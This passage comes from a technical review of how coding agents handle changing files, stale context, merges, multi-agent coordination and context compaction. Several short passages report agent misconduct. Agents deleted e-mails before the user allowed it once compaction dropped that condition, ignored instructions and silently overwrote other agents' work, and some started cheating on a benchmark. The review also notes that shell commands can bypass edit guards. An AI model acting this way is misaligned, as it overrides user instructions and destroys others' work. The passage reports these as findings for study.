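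2. **Edit the authoritative value, then its dependents.** If one of these edits changes something that other parts use, the agent adds those parts to the list.

3. **Search again for the old value and its paraphrases.** The agent should be able to explain every match that remains. New names found during the edits may lead to more files. *Multi-Agent Coordinated Rename Refactoring* (2026) describes agents that alternate between searching and editing in this way until they find nothing more to change.

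4. **Check the result without relying on the list.** The agent runs the build and the tests, then rereads the documents with the new fact in mind. The list shows whether it did what it planned, but a fresh reading can find a sentence that the plan left out.

The last step matters most for paraphrases, because Opus missed so many of them after making a plan. Kruthof suggests testing agents that check and then revise, but didn't test any, so it's unclear how many of the missed sentences a second pass would catch.

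### Stating each fact once

Much of this work exists because the retention period is written separately in several places. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) note in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* that when two places in a codebase contain different versions of a fact, nothing marks which one is current. If the company stores the number only in the configuration file, everything else can take it from there. The deletion program reads the setting when it runs. The privacy policy and help page contain a placeholder, which a small program fills in whenever the company publishes them. A spreadsheet cell works the same way when it contains a formula instead of a typed number.

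The officer then changes one line, and the agent doesn't have to find the copies. In EditPropBench, about 77% of dependent sentences repeat a number or its standard label, which a template could fill in. Models already handle such sentences well when they have the whole manuscript in context. Templates probably help more in a project folder, where an agent may never open the help page.

Generated text can't keep a loose description such as "a few hundred items" accurate, but an author can often delete the description or use the generated number instead. Some copies, such as a translated page or a signed document, are hard to generate. A program can still compare the number in the copy with the configuration file and report a mismatch.

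A single source also spreads mistakes. If someone types 450 instead of 45, every generated page will show 450 days. The old test would have caught this because it contained its own copy of the number. If the test now reads the expected number from the configuration file, it will pass whatever the number is. A more useful test would check the setting against a separate fact, such as the 60-day limit in the hospital contract. It would allow the change to 45 days and reject both 450 and the support manager's later request for 90.

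## Noticing and merging changes made by others

When a company keeps its retention period in one file, the pages and programs that read that file pick up every change, but the copy in an agent's context does not update.

### When a reading goes out of date

Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, give a formal definition of a stale observation. If an agent reads a resource R, such as a file, at step i, the result enters its context as an observation:

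oᵢ = readᵢ(R)

The observation is stale at a later step j if it is still in the context and reading R again would give a different result:

stale(oᵢ, j) ⟺ oᵢ ∈ Cʲ and oᵢ ≠ readⱼ(R)

Here Cʲ is the context at step j, so an outdated reading stops counting as stale once compaction removes it. The summary that replaces it may still repeat the old value.

In one example, an agent reads a web shop's configuration file, which gives free shipping to orders of 100 or more. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50 without the agent seeing the change. When a user asks whether an order of 60 qualifies, the agent answers no, which would have been right before the edit. The same can happen with a database record or the status of a bug report.

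The definition compares text, so it misses readings whose text is unchanged but whose meaning has changed. *StateTape* (2026) gives the example of a function, `read_config`, that calls another function named `load`. If the agent switches `load` to a version that reads a different file format, the text of `read_config` stays the same but its behaviour changes. StateTape uses a graph of which functions call which to flag such readings for review. Documents have this problem too. If someone broadens the definition of "activity log" at the top of a privacy policy, every later sentence about activity logs covers more than it did.

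### Warning the model or correcting its context

When a file changes, a harness can notify the model or correct the old text in the model's context. Liu, Fang and Qian built Concord, which corrects the context. Each time the model reads a file, Concord stores the file's location, the lines the model read and a hash of the file's contents. When the file changes, Concord checks whether the changed lines overlap with the lines the model read. If the change is small, Concord replaces the old text with the new. If it is large, Concord removes the old text and tells the model to read the file again.

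The team tested this in October 2026 with 40 questions from HotpotQA, a public dataset in which each question requires facts from several documents. They turned the documents into files and altered facts that the answers depended on, such as dates or names. As soon as the agent read an altered fact, the test software restored the original. An agent that relied on its first reading would usually get the question wrong. The table shows how many of the 40 questions each model answered correctly.

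| Help given to the agent | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| An alert naming the changed file | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| A tool showing the diff, which it had to use before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Concord | 40 | 40 | 40 |

All three models answered every question correctly when nobody altered the files, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't explain the errors.

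Alerts helped mainly when they led the agent to read the file again. GLM 5.2 answered 17 of 18 questions correctly when it reread a file after an alert, and 6 of 22 when it didn't. Some harnesses, such as Claude Code, give only an alert. Diffs worked better than alerts, but agents used 60% to 83% more tokens with diffs than with no help. With Concord, they used 5% to 15% fewer. Token counts may overstate that saving, because changing earlier text also loses the discount for cached text.

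Concord's perfect score depends a lot on the experiment's setup. The prototype detects only changes made through one editing tool, and the experiment was designed around changes it could detect. If the compliance officer edited the privacy policy in her own word processor, this version of Concord would miss the change. The agents answered questions but made no edits and couldn't run tests, so the results don't show how often stale text damages a real project, or how often a failed edit would have exposed the problem first. The scores without help may be too high, since HotpotQA dates from 2018 and the models could have learned some of the original answers in training.

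Concord also doesn't correct conclusions the model has already drawn. Suppose an agent reads that the retention period is 30 days and plans to write "thirty days" on three pages. The officer then changes the period to 45 days. Concord can correct the reading, but the plan still contains the old number, and so does any summary based on it. Liu and colleagues leave this problem to future work. Until a harness can trace which conclusions came from which readings, the safest response to a changed file is to have the agent reread the file and check its plan.

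### Refusing to overwrite a newer version

Even if the model never notices a change, the harness can stop it from overwriting someone else's work. The usual guard has four steps:

1. When the agent reads a file, the harness stores a hash of its contents or the time of its last modification.
2. Before applying an edit, the harness calculates the hash or checks the time again.
3. If the two values match, it applies the edit and stores the new value.
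4. If they differ, it leaves the file alone and tells the model to read it again.

The guard is most useful when the model rewrites a whole file. Suppose the officer adds the rule about closed accounts to the policy while an agent is preparing a new version. Without the guard, the harness would save the agent's version over hers, deleting the rule, and report no error. A search-and-replace edit elsewhere in the policy would leave her rule in place, but it could still change a sentence whose meaning depends on that rule.

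Several harnesses reject an edit if the file has changed since the agent last read it. *Orchestral AI* (Roman and Roman, 2026) describes one that compares hashes and includes in its error message the times when the agent last read the file and when the file changed. Bui's OpenDev compares times instead. When an edit fails this check, OpenDev also adds an instruction to reread the file and try again, because models that received only the error message often apologised without trying to recover.

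Hashes detect changes more reliably than modification times or version counters. Saving a file without altering it updates its modification time, which causes false alarms, and some programs can restore an old time after a real change. *Aegis OS* (2026) describes a system that gives each coding agent a private copy of a project. To save time, the system skips files whose size and modification time haven't changed, so it would miss an edit that preserved both. Version counters can also be wrong. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026) describes a case in which an agent reread an unchanged file, but the harness increased the file's version number anyway and marked five earlier tool results as outdated.

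A model that changes files by running commands in a shell can bypass the guard, which is usually part of the harness's own editing tool. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a harness whose file tools compared hashes before writing. One version removed those tools, and the guard with them, and left the model with a shell. Models that were good at shell commands still worked effectively in that version, and at much lower cost, which gives harness builders a reason to drop the tools that protect other people's edits. A harness can scan every file for changes after each command, but by then the command may already have overwritten something.

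The guard can also miss changes to other files, because it normally checks only the file that the agent is about to change. It would have allowed the help page paragraph that the agent based on an old version of the policy.

Another team, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, closed this gap with a system called STORM, which accepts an edit only if

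version read = current version, for every file the agent has read

If any of those files has changed, STORM rejects the edit. It returns the current text of the file the agent tried to change, a diff if someone else has edited that file, and a list of the other files that are out of date. It also briefly reserves the file for the agent, so two agents don't keep invalidating each other's edits.

The stricter rule would have caught the help page error, but it would also reject many harmless edits. Agents read many more files than they edit, and a change to any file they have read would block the next edit. Comparing only the lines the agent read, as Concord does, would reduce false alarms.

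### Spreadsheets, PDFs and their searchable copies

Agents usually search office files, such as spreadsheets and PDFs, through text that a program has extracted from them, but they edit the original files. The extracted text is one more copy that can go out of date. If an agent changes cell B12 in a budget, a search of the extracted text may still return the old figure.

*StagedWorkspace* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) describes a workspace that stores the original file's hash with each piece of extracted text. After each group of tool calls that changes files, the workspace compares the hashes again. It marks any text that no longer matches its file as stale and extracts it again in the background. Each proposed edit also carries the hash of the version it started from. If the accepted version has changed since then, the workspace holds the edit back for the agent or a reviewer to resolve.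 Four of the six authors are affiliated with the company Raycaster AI.

In August 2026 the team reported two experiments in which they removed parts of the system. The first compared agents that had both the original files and the extracted text with agents that had only one of them. On OfficeQA Pro, a set of 133 questions about US Treasury bulletins, GPT-5.4 answered 64.7% correctly with both, 58.6% with only the text and 52.6% with only the originals. Across three models, agents with both scored 8.3 to 12.1 percentage points higher than agents with only the originals.

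The pattern was different on APEX-Agents, a set of consulting, banking and legal tasks in which agents often have to produce a file. Agents with both the originals and the extracted text scored 4.7 to 9.2 points higher than agents with only the extracted text. They scored 1.0 to 4.0 points higher than agents with only the originals, but those differences were not statistically significant.

The second experiment used 57 APEX tasks that involved editing files. Letting the agent see a diff of its changes before submitting them raised the average score by 2.5 points for Gemini 3 Flash, 3.8 for GPT-5.4 Nano and 8.5 for GPT-5.4 Mini. These results are encouraging, but the sample is small.

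Neither experiment tested the protection against stale text. Every version of the system that used extracted text also used hashes, and the Treasury questions involved no editing, so nothing in those files could go out of date. The results support giving agents two views of a file and a diff of their own work, but they don't show how many errors the hashes prevent.

### Taking turns, or working at the same time

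A lock is the simplest way to prevent two editors from changing the same thing at once. Only one editor can write at a time, and everyone else waits. *Cassette-Editor* (Zeng and Zhong, 2026) uses a lock in a video editor that a person shares with an agent. While the agent works on a request, the program blocks the person's edits. If the agent pauses and the person changes something, the agent can't continue that job. When it starts its next job, it must read the current version before it can make edits. These rules are strict, but an edit based on an old version could land in the wrong place, because shortening one video clip can move every clip and title after it.

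The person and the agent share one editing history, in which each accepted change is a single step. Either of them can undo the other's steps. To reverse an early change but keep the later ones, the agent looks up the earlier version of that part of the project and makes a new edit that restores it.

Zeng and Zhong gave GPT-6 Luna 31 editing requests, three times each. It completed 92 of the 93 attempts with the full system and 48 with a more basic set of tools. Both versions had the lock and the shared history, so the improvement came from other features, such as moving later clips automatically. Nobody else edited the video during an attempt, and the team hasn't measured what happens when a person and an agent take turns over a long project.

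Many people would rather not wait for a lock to be released. In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied professional designers working beside an agent in the design program Figma. In the first study, ten designers could watch the agent work step by step on a shared page. Most wanted to join in by fixing details or showing the agent what they meant. But the agent only compared the page before and after each step, so it couldn't tell the designer's changes from its own. It sometimes misread or reversed the designer's changes, and designers who experienced this stopped intervening.

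The team then built a second agent, CLEO, that recorded who had made each change and updated its plan when the designer's edits required it. Twelve designers used it for 255 turns. In 33.7% of those turns, the designer worked on the page while the agent was also working. Some edited the same element as the agent or finished a part that it hadn't reached yet. Others copied an unfinished piece and developed it separately. In 29.8% of turns, the designers left the agent alone.

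Designers stepped in because the quality of the agent's work dropped (15.3% of turns) or because they wanted to see or use part of the result early (14.5%), among other reasons. A lock would have prevented both kinds of help. The study doesn't show that working together produced better designs or fewer errors, because it had no comparison group and didn't measure either. The designers were also working on pages, where a misplaced button is easy to see. An officer who edits a policy beside an agent would have more trouble noticing that it had reversed the meaning of one of her sentences.

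Still, recording who made each change would be useful in text as well. An agent that finds an unexpected seven-day rule in the policy could take it for its own mistake and delete it. A label showing that the officer added the rule ten minutes ago would give the agent a reason to keep it.

### Separate copies and three-way merges

Programmers usually avoid waiting by working on separate copies. In Git, the most widely used version control program, a branch is a separate line of changes, and a worktree is a folder that contains the files of one branch. The officer and the agent can edit in separate worktrees and combine their changes later.

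Combining them requires a three-way merge. Git compares each editor's version with the base, which is the last version that both had in common. Here is what happens to a line containing the retention period:

| Base | Officer's version | Agent's version | Merged result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 45 | 30 | 45 |
| 30 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 30 | 45 | 60 | Conflict, for someone to resolve |

Without the base, Git couldn't tell whether a file with 30 or a file with 45 had the original number. Git also has to line up passages that have moved. In an example from *Aegis OS*, one agent inserts three lines at the top of a file while another edits a function 40 lines further down. The system compares both versions with the base, allows for the shift in line numbers and keeps both changes.

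A merge that reports no conflict can still produce a broken program. Suppose the setting is now `retention_days: 45`. A programmer renames it to `log_retention_days`, because the company has started keeping other kinds of data, and updates the deletion program and its test. Meanwhile, an agent in another worktree adds an e-mail that tells customers when their logs will disappear. It hasn't seen the new name, so it uses the old one. After the merge, the project contains these two lines in different files:

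```
log_retention_days: 45

days = settings.get("retention_days", 30)
```

The second line, in Python, looks up `retention_days` and uses 30 if no such setting exists. The setting existed in the agent's own worktree, so the e-mail correctly gave 45 days there. The merged project doesn't have that setting, so customers now receive an e-mail that wrongly says 30 days. Git found no conflict because the two editors changed different files. The deletion test passes, and a test of the e-mail would also pass if the agent wrote it with made-up settings that use the old name.

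If the agent had left out the fallback value of 30, the e-mail program would have stopped with an error when it ran, making the mistake easier to find. In some other programming languages, the compiler would have reported the missing name before anyone ran the program. To catch such errors, Aegis OS merges changes into a private copy and runs a verification command there, such as a build. If the command fails, the system leaves the shared files alone and returns the error to the agent. This catches a call to a function that no longer exists, but not the fallback to 30, unless the command includes a test that sends the e-mail with the company's real settings.

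Another precaution is to list every name that one branch removed or changed, then search for those names in the text that the other branch added. Here, a whole-word search for `retention_days` would find the agent's line. The same search helps with documents, which have no compiler. If one editor deletes the definition of "trial account" from a policy while another adds a sentence about trial accounts, the merge will succeed and leave readers with an undefined term.

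### Text that merges itself

Some shared editors store the document in a conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT), a structure designed so that separate copies can always merge automatically and users never have to resolve a conflict. In a typical CRDT for text, every character has a permanent identifier and a recorded position relative to its neighbours. When someone types or deletes a character, the program sends that change to every other copy. The copies end up identical even if they receive the changes in different orders.

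A CRDT can leave every copy identical but wrong. Suppose the policy requires logs to be deleted after 30 days, and the officer changes the number to 45 at the same moment as an agent changes it to 60. Both edits delete the 3 and the 0, and each inserts two new digits in the same place. The CRDT keeps all four new digits, so the period in every copy may now be 4560 days. Git would have reported a conflict on that line.

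*CodeCRDT* (2025) tested this approach with coding agents in 600 trials. The agents shared one document and claimed tasks from it, so that no two agents did the same task. Their copies of the text always became identical, but the code still contained conflicts in meaning. Working in parallel was 11% to 52% faster per character of code on five of six tasks. That measure is generous, because the parallel agents also wrote more code, sometimes so much that the whole job took longer.

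### Coding agents in parallel

Tests with several coding agents show how much the method of coordination matters, though their results partly disagree. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, March 2026) tested CAID, a system in which a manager agent divides the work among several others, each with its own worktree. When an agent finishes, the manager merges its branch. If there is a conflict, that agent has to fetch the latest version and resolve the conflict.

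Two months later, Liu, Chen and colleagues compared this method with STORM, in which all the agents work in one folder and the system rejects edits based on outdated files. One member of the STORM team works for Cortices AI, which makes software for managing agents. Both teams used Commit0-Lite, a set of 16 Python libraries that the agents must write from scratch, with up to four agents working under the manager. The table shows the average share of tests that the finished code passed.

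| Model | Test | One agent | Separate worktrees | Shared folder with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | CAID | 53.1% | 59.1% | – |
| MiniMax 2.5 | CAID | 42.3% | 57.0% | – |
| GLM 4.7 | CAID | 42.9% | 46.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | STORM | 66.4% | 63.8% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | STORM | 75.3% | 57.4% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | STORM | 65.2% | 44.0% | 63.2% |

Worktrees helped every model in the first test and hurt every model in the second. The single agents in the second test were much stronger, so extra agents had less to add. The STORM team also ran the worktree method itself, so differences in setup may have contributed too. The 14.7-point gain in Geng and Neubig's summary is for MiniMax 2.5, which improved the most. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 6 points, but cost about four times as much and took more than twice as long.

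STORM beat worktrees with all three models, but with two of them a single agent did better than STORM. If every test counts equally, which gives large libraries more weight, STORM scored highest with every model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it passed 46.2% of all tests, compared with 20.7% for a single agent. Parallel work therefore seems to help mainly on projects too large for one agent to finish within its limits.

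The two teams also put agents in a shared folder and told them to stay out of one another's files, but no system enforced this. In Geng and Neubig's tests, this setup scored 56.1% on Commit0-Lite, between the scores for a single agent and for separate worktrees. On PaperBench, where agents write the code to reproduce a research paper, it scored 55.5%, below both the single agent (57.2%) and worktrees (63.3%). In the STORM test, the same kind of instruction scored 65.4%, about the same as worktrees. Liu, Chen and colleagues report that agents often ignored the instructions and silently overwrote one another's work.

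It isn't clear how much of STORM's advantage comes from rejecting outdated edits. Its agents also had to leave a short comment above each block of code explaining its purpose, and the team didn't test the two features separately. Good planning may also account for some of the gain. In one example, the manager noticed that two files depended on each other and gave both to the same agent, whose work then passed its first review. With worktrees, the same dependency caused a merge conflict and a second round of work.

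STORM's advantage over worktrees was largest in projects whose parts depended heavily on one another, where STORM passed 70.9% of tests and worktrees passed 36.3%. However, the team grouped projects partly by how often a reviewer or the system had rejected work on them, so a project could count as highly interconnected because the agents had already had trouble with it. With only 16 projects in three groups, a few bad results could also change the averages a lot.

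CAID and STORM also had different results when more agents were added. CAID did worse with eight agents than with four, because the agents worked on closely related code and spent more effort on merging. STORM kept improving, from 71.3% with up to two agents to 87.1% with up to eight. Its total cost rose from $199 to $429, while its total time stayed at about 13 hours.

Tasks can depend on each other even when the work is divided by file. When STORM's manager had four agents to assign, 91.4% of the tasks involved only one file, yet half of them showed signs of depending on other tasks. The choice of tasks also matters. In two CAID runs on the same library, the code passed 8.7% and 34.3% of tests. In the weaker run, the manager never assigned anyone to a file that much of the library needed.

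*CooperBench* (2026) tests how agents cooperate as equals, without a manager. Two agents start from the same version of a project, and each must add a different feature without seeing the other's instructions. They can message each other while they work. The benchmark then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The features overlap but are compatible, and each has a known working solution, so a failure can't be blamed on an impossible assignment. Geng and Neubig cite the results as evidence that simultaneous changes and merge conflicts are still a main cause of failure when agents lack tools such as separate worktrees and explicit merges.

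## Keeping decisions when a conversation is shortened or restarted

A merge can combine the officer's version of a file with the agent's, but neither version records why the retention period is 45 days. Besides the rejected options and postponed jobs described earlier, Leth lists other things missing from files, such as constraints that exist only because of something one user once did, and approaches that somebody tried and abandoned. An agent that has read the entire codebase can therefore still repeat an approach that failed.

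Most of this information starts out in a conversation, and the model can lose track of it there even before the harness shortens anything.

### Requirements that arrive a few at a time

People seldom state everything they want in their first message. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much this hurts models' performance. They split each of 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one conversation, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, he wants 60, and 2 melt every 15 minutes.

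The 15 models, which included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 39% lower on average when they received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. Rewording the instruction into pieces explains little of the drop, because the models kept 95.1% of their original score when the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a bulleted list.

The team ran each conversation ten times and measured aptitude, the score at the 90th percentile of those runs, and unreliability, the distance between the 90th and 10th percentiles. In the split conversations, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. So the models could still do most of the tasks, but failed at them much more often. They tended to give a full answer before they had all the requirements, guess the missing ones and then build on that answer. They also gave too much weight to the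 first and last messages.

The problem also appeared in a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini that split an instruction into just two messages, a less extreme test than revealing one detail per message.

Repeating the requirements in the same conversation helped less than giving them together in a new one. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 when it received the original instruction all at once and 59.1 when the instruction arrived in pieces. Repeating all the earlier pieces with each new one raised the score to 65.3, and a full recap at the end raised it to 76.6. When the same pieces were sent in a single message with no earlier conversation, the model scored 90.9. The recap recovered about half of the loss and the new conversation more than nine-tenths, so something in the old conversation was still lowering the score.

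The model's own replies cause part of the drop in performance. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that performance on maths problems partly recovered when the researchers removed those replies from the context. In some of the recovered cases, the model had invented a detail early on and kept using it until it reached a wrong answer.

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the split-instruction test with newer models. The loss was 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 16.4 for Grok 4.5, compared with 19.3 for GPT-4o. The team then replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. In pass-or-fail tasks, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes, but it also turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of those results would probably have changed on a rerun with the earlier replies intact.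 Scores rose by 22.3 points when the model had to choose software commands, but they fell by 13.3 points when it had to write code, perhaps because earlier replies contained code worth keeping. Deleting all of a model's earlier replies is therefore a poor general rule.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the cause is a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret it, not a lack of capability. Models' high scores with complete instructions are consistent with that. Training can also recover most of the lost performance. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to perform 92% to 100% as well over several messages as they did with a single message.

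Editing is also difficult because people change requirements as well as adding them. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) describes Gemini 3.1 Pro reporting an outdated price after a user had revised it several times, with the old prices still in the model's earlier replies. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were more consistent. In one coding dialogue from *SWE-Journey* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol found the right code and changed its edit each time the user corrected the request. In another, at turn 24, Claude Opus 5 noticed that a shortcut the user proposed didn't match the user's stated purpose, and asked two questions before editing. These are single examples, but they suggest that current models can follow a changing request for quite a long time.

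### How compaction works

A long enough session outgrows the context window, or at least the part of it that the model uses well. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe how Codex then shortens the history:

1. Codex sets a token threshold for each model, somewhat below the size of its window. Crossing the threshold starts compaction.
2. The harness adds a fixed instruction to the end of the full history and sends everything to the model. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the instruction, which requests "a handoff summary for another LLM that will resume the task". It asks for progress and decisions, constraints and preferences, next steps, and any essential data.
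3. The model writes the summary, and the harness puts it in place of the history. A short introduction explains that another model began the job.
4. Work continues until the context fills up again. The next summary covers the previous summary and whatever has happened since.

Tirmazi and colleagues note that Codex then shows a warning that accuracy may suffer in long conversations and after repeated compaction.

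Other harnesses try simpler measures before summarising. When the context is 80% full, Bui's OpenDev replaces old tool results with pointers of about 15 tokens to files that hold the full text. At 85% it deletes some old results, and at 90% it keeps only the latest ones. At 99% it saves the whole conversation to a file and has a model summarise the middle, leaving the most recent messages word for word. The summary lists every file the agent has read or changed and gives the location of the saved conversation. Bui reports that these stages cut the peak space used by tool results by about 54% and often made the final stage unnecessary.

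A harness could avoid summarising earlier summaries by going back to the full transcript every time. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that, with Claude Fable 5, reading 800,000 tokens of history and writing a 100,000-token summary would cost $13, and the writing alone would take about 26 minutes. Most of that time and much of that cost depend on the summary's length, so short summaries are more practical. OpenDev keeps a separate summary of at most 500 characters for planning. It rewrites this summary from the full history after every five new messages because errors accumulated when it summarised earlier summaries.

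### What summaries lose

The model has to write a summary before anyone knows what the next question will be. Suppose one person reads the whole history and sends a single message to a second person, who must then answer questions without writing back. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that the shortest message that works is exactly as long as the shortest adequate summary. For example, if a project has 1,000 switches that can each be on or off independently, a summary that always lets a reader tell the state of any switch needs at least 1,000 bits.

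Real summaries fall well short of this limit on some material. The team gave Anthropic's compaction service a set of 15,000 items and told it that all later questions would ask whether a particular item was in the set. The answers were little better than guesses. A Bloom filter, a compact data structure designed for such questions, made far fewer errors at the same size. This is an extreme test for a prose summary, but an agent that has checked 400 files for an old setting has the same problem on a smaller scale, and it should save the list of files it has checked to a file.

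Constraints are more worrying, because their loss can go unnoticed. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b to suggest e-mails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, a message such as "continue" led it to delete e-mails in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the condition. When the condition was repeated after compaction, the agent deleted e-mails in 13 sessions. An agent can therefore break a rule that is still in its context, but it is much more likely to do so when the rule has been lost.

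In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted constraints into contexts of about 100,000 tokens, and on average 17% survived compaction. Most of the summarising models were open, and the team built many of the contexts by joining separate conversations on similar topics, so the results may not carry over to a single continuous session. GPT-5.4-mini did better in some settings, keeping between 6.7% and 98% of the constraints depending on the material. But no method kept more than 28.6% of the 126 real constraints taken from software bug reports.

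Adding "This is an important constraint" raised the survival rate of constraints from 24.4% to 38.3% in one comparison. Constraints near the end of the conversation usually survived more often than those at the beginning. On one set of agent logs, about 90% survived when the whole context was only 10,000 tokens long.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found much better results in real coding sessions with Claude Code. Of 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction, 81% were still in the summary. When a second model judged the same summaries, the figure was 75.5%. Summaries omitted 6.2% of the statements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Wang and colleagues found that instructions about how to work survived least often.

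In the officer's session, the instruction "raise the period to 45 days" would probably survive, and if it didn't, an agent could recover it from the configuration file. "Ask me before you change anything customers can read" is the kind of instruction that gets lost, and it is recorded only in the conversation.

Salle and colleagues saw the same thing on ProgramBench, where agents rebuild an existing program without its source code. The task has three rules against cheating: no copying, no internet access, and an original implementation. Although the instruction for writing summaries explicitly asked for constraints, summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 of the three rules, those by GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and those by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

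The first summary in a run omitted 0.92 rules on average, and the tenth omitted 1.93. Part of that rise may come from the mix of models, since the two OpenAI models compacted far more often than Opus and so produced more of the later summaries. But a rule left out of one summary can't reappear in the next. The missing rules can't explain why some agents started cheating, because those agents started before their first compaction.

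Benchmark scores barely measure whether an agent keeps earlier decisions after its conversation is shortened. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about equally well whether the harness compacted the conversation early or late, because their progress was saved in files they could reread. A score for the finished program doesn't measure whether the agent followed an instruction to leave something alone.

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, copy any constraint from each user message into a separate list, which the harness adds after every summary. More than 90% of constraints then survived, and agents followed them in 93% to 96% of test questions. The model only adds to the list, so a version for real use would also have to remove constraints that the user withdraws. In many coding sessions, the user's messages are so short that the harness could keep all of them word for word.

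### Four ways to make room

Summarising is only one way to free space, and each method loses something different.

| Method | What leaves the context | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping old tool output | Old file readings, search results and test logs | The agent has to repeat some work, and the context still fills up eventually |
| Summarising | Everything the summary doesn't mention | Instructions disappear without a warning |
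| Letting the model edit its context | Whatever the model deletes or rewrites | The model may delete something it needs later |
| Starting a new session | The entire conversation | Anything that nobody wrote down is gone |

Dropping old tool output is the safest first step in shortening a conversation, because it keeps the user's words intact and removes some outdated results. When Salle and colleagues combined this with summarising, the agents did about as well as with summarising alone.

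None of their other variations improved on an ordinary summary either, and some lowered scores. On the paper-reproduction benchmark PaperBench, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43 when the harness removed the model's earlier reasoning before summarising, and by the same amount when the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries. Neither change lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score. Saving the full history to a file, as OpenDev does, made little difference to either model and lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score from 0.38 to about 0.24. These figures are rough because they come from three papers with two runs each, but they suggest that a compaction method that works for one model may not suit another.

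*Editing as Language* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained models to edit their own context as they work. Software divides the context into numbered blocks, such as one for each tool result. While writing a reply, the model can output special tokens that delete a block, replace it with shorter text or add a note. The software applies these edits before the model continues. A typical edit removes from the context a file the model has finished with, or reduces a long test log to one line.

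To create training examples, the team had the model GLM 5.3 add edits to nearly 180,000 recorded agent runs. It first used hindsight to find when each block in a run stopped being useful, then wrote the edits using only what the agent could have seen at that point. The table shows the results for two open models, averaged over one terminal benchmark and three based on software bug reports.

| Model and method | Tasks solved | Tokens per task |
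|---|---|---|
| LongCat, summarising when full | 48.3% | 7.76 million |
| LongCat, editing through ordinary tool calls | 47.3% | 7.29 million |
| LongCat, editing with special tokens | 53.9% | 4.96 million |
| Qwen3.6, summarising when full | 52.4% | 4.21 million |
| Qwen3.6, editing with special tokens | 56.9% | 3.57 million |

Editing had a larger advantage over summarising when the token limit was lower. With a limit of 48,000 tokens on the terminal benchmark, LongCat solved 30.3% of tasks with editing and 20.2% with summarising. Reprocessing the text after each edit took less than 0.5% of the running time.

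The editing models had extra training that the summarising models didn't, which could account for some of the gain. It probably doesn't account for all of it, because the version that edited through tool calls learned from the same examples and didn't improve. Deng and colleagues tested the tool-call version only on LongCat, though, and every score comes from a single run.

A more serious gap for keeping decisions is that the model can rewrite the user's request, although the software protects the system's standing instructions from editing. A harness could protect the user's messages in the same way. The benchmarks count solved tasks, so they don't show whether constraints in the request survive the model's edits. In a check of 40 annotated runs from the training examples, 37.5% contained at least one faulty edit, compared with 80% and 100% for simpler ways of producing the examples.

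A new session clears everything from the model's context, including its early guesses and false starts. The GPT-4o experiment suggests that clearing those can help a lot when the new session begins with a complete set of requirements. But an agent in the middle of a large change also has half-finished work to carry over, which the experiment did not involve. The agent can write its state and open questions to a file before the restart, and the officer can read and correct the file before the new session loads it.

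### Instruction files

An instruction file such as AGENTS.md is the simplest record to carry over, because the harness loads it every time. Its benefits in controlled tests have been modest. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that agents followed the instructions in these files and tested and explored more thoroughly as a result, but didn't solve significantly more tasks. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which Codex agents took less time and used fewer tokens when they had these files.

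A team that depends on such a file needn't be alarmed by the first result, because benchmarks of this kind check whether the agent fixed a bug. An instruction such as "never change the hospital's export format" may never matter in such a test, yet prevent an expensive mistake once a year. The result does count against filling the file with descriptions of the codebase, since they soon become outdated and the agent can get the same information by searching.

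Instructions also lose influence as a session grows. Bui describes agents that at first ran the tests after every edit, as instructed, but had stopped after about 20 tool calls, even though the instruction was still in the context. OpenDev now adds a short reminder when it detects certain situations, such as an agent about to finish with items left on its task list. It sends the reminder as a user message because reminders sent as system instructions had less effect. It gives at most two reminders about unfinished tasks, since the model starts to ignore them if they are repeated constantly. Bui reports better compliance but gives no figures.

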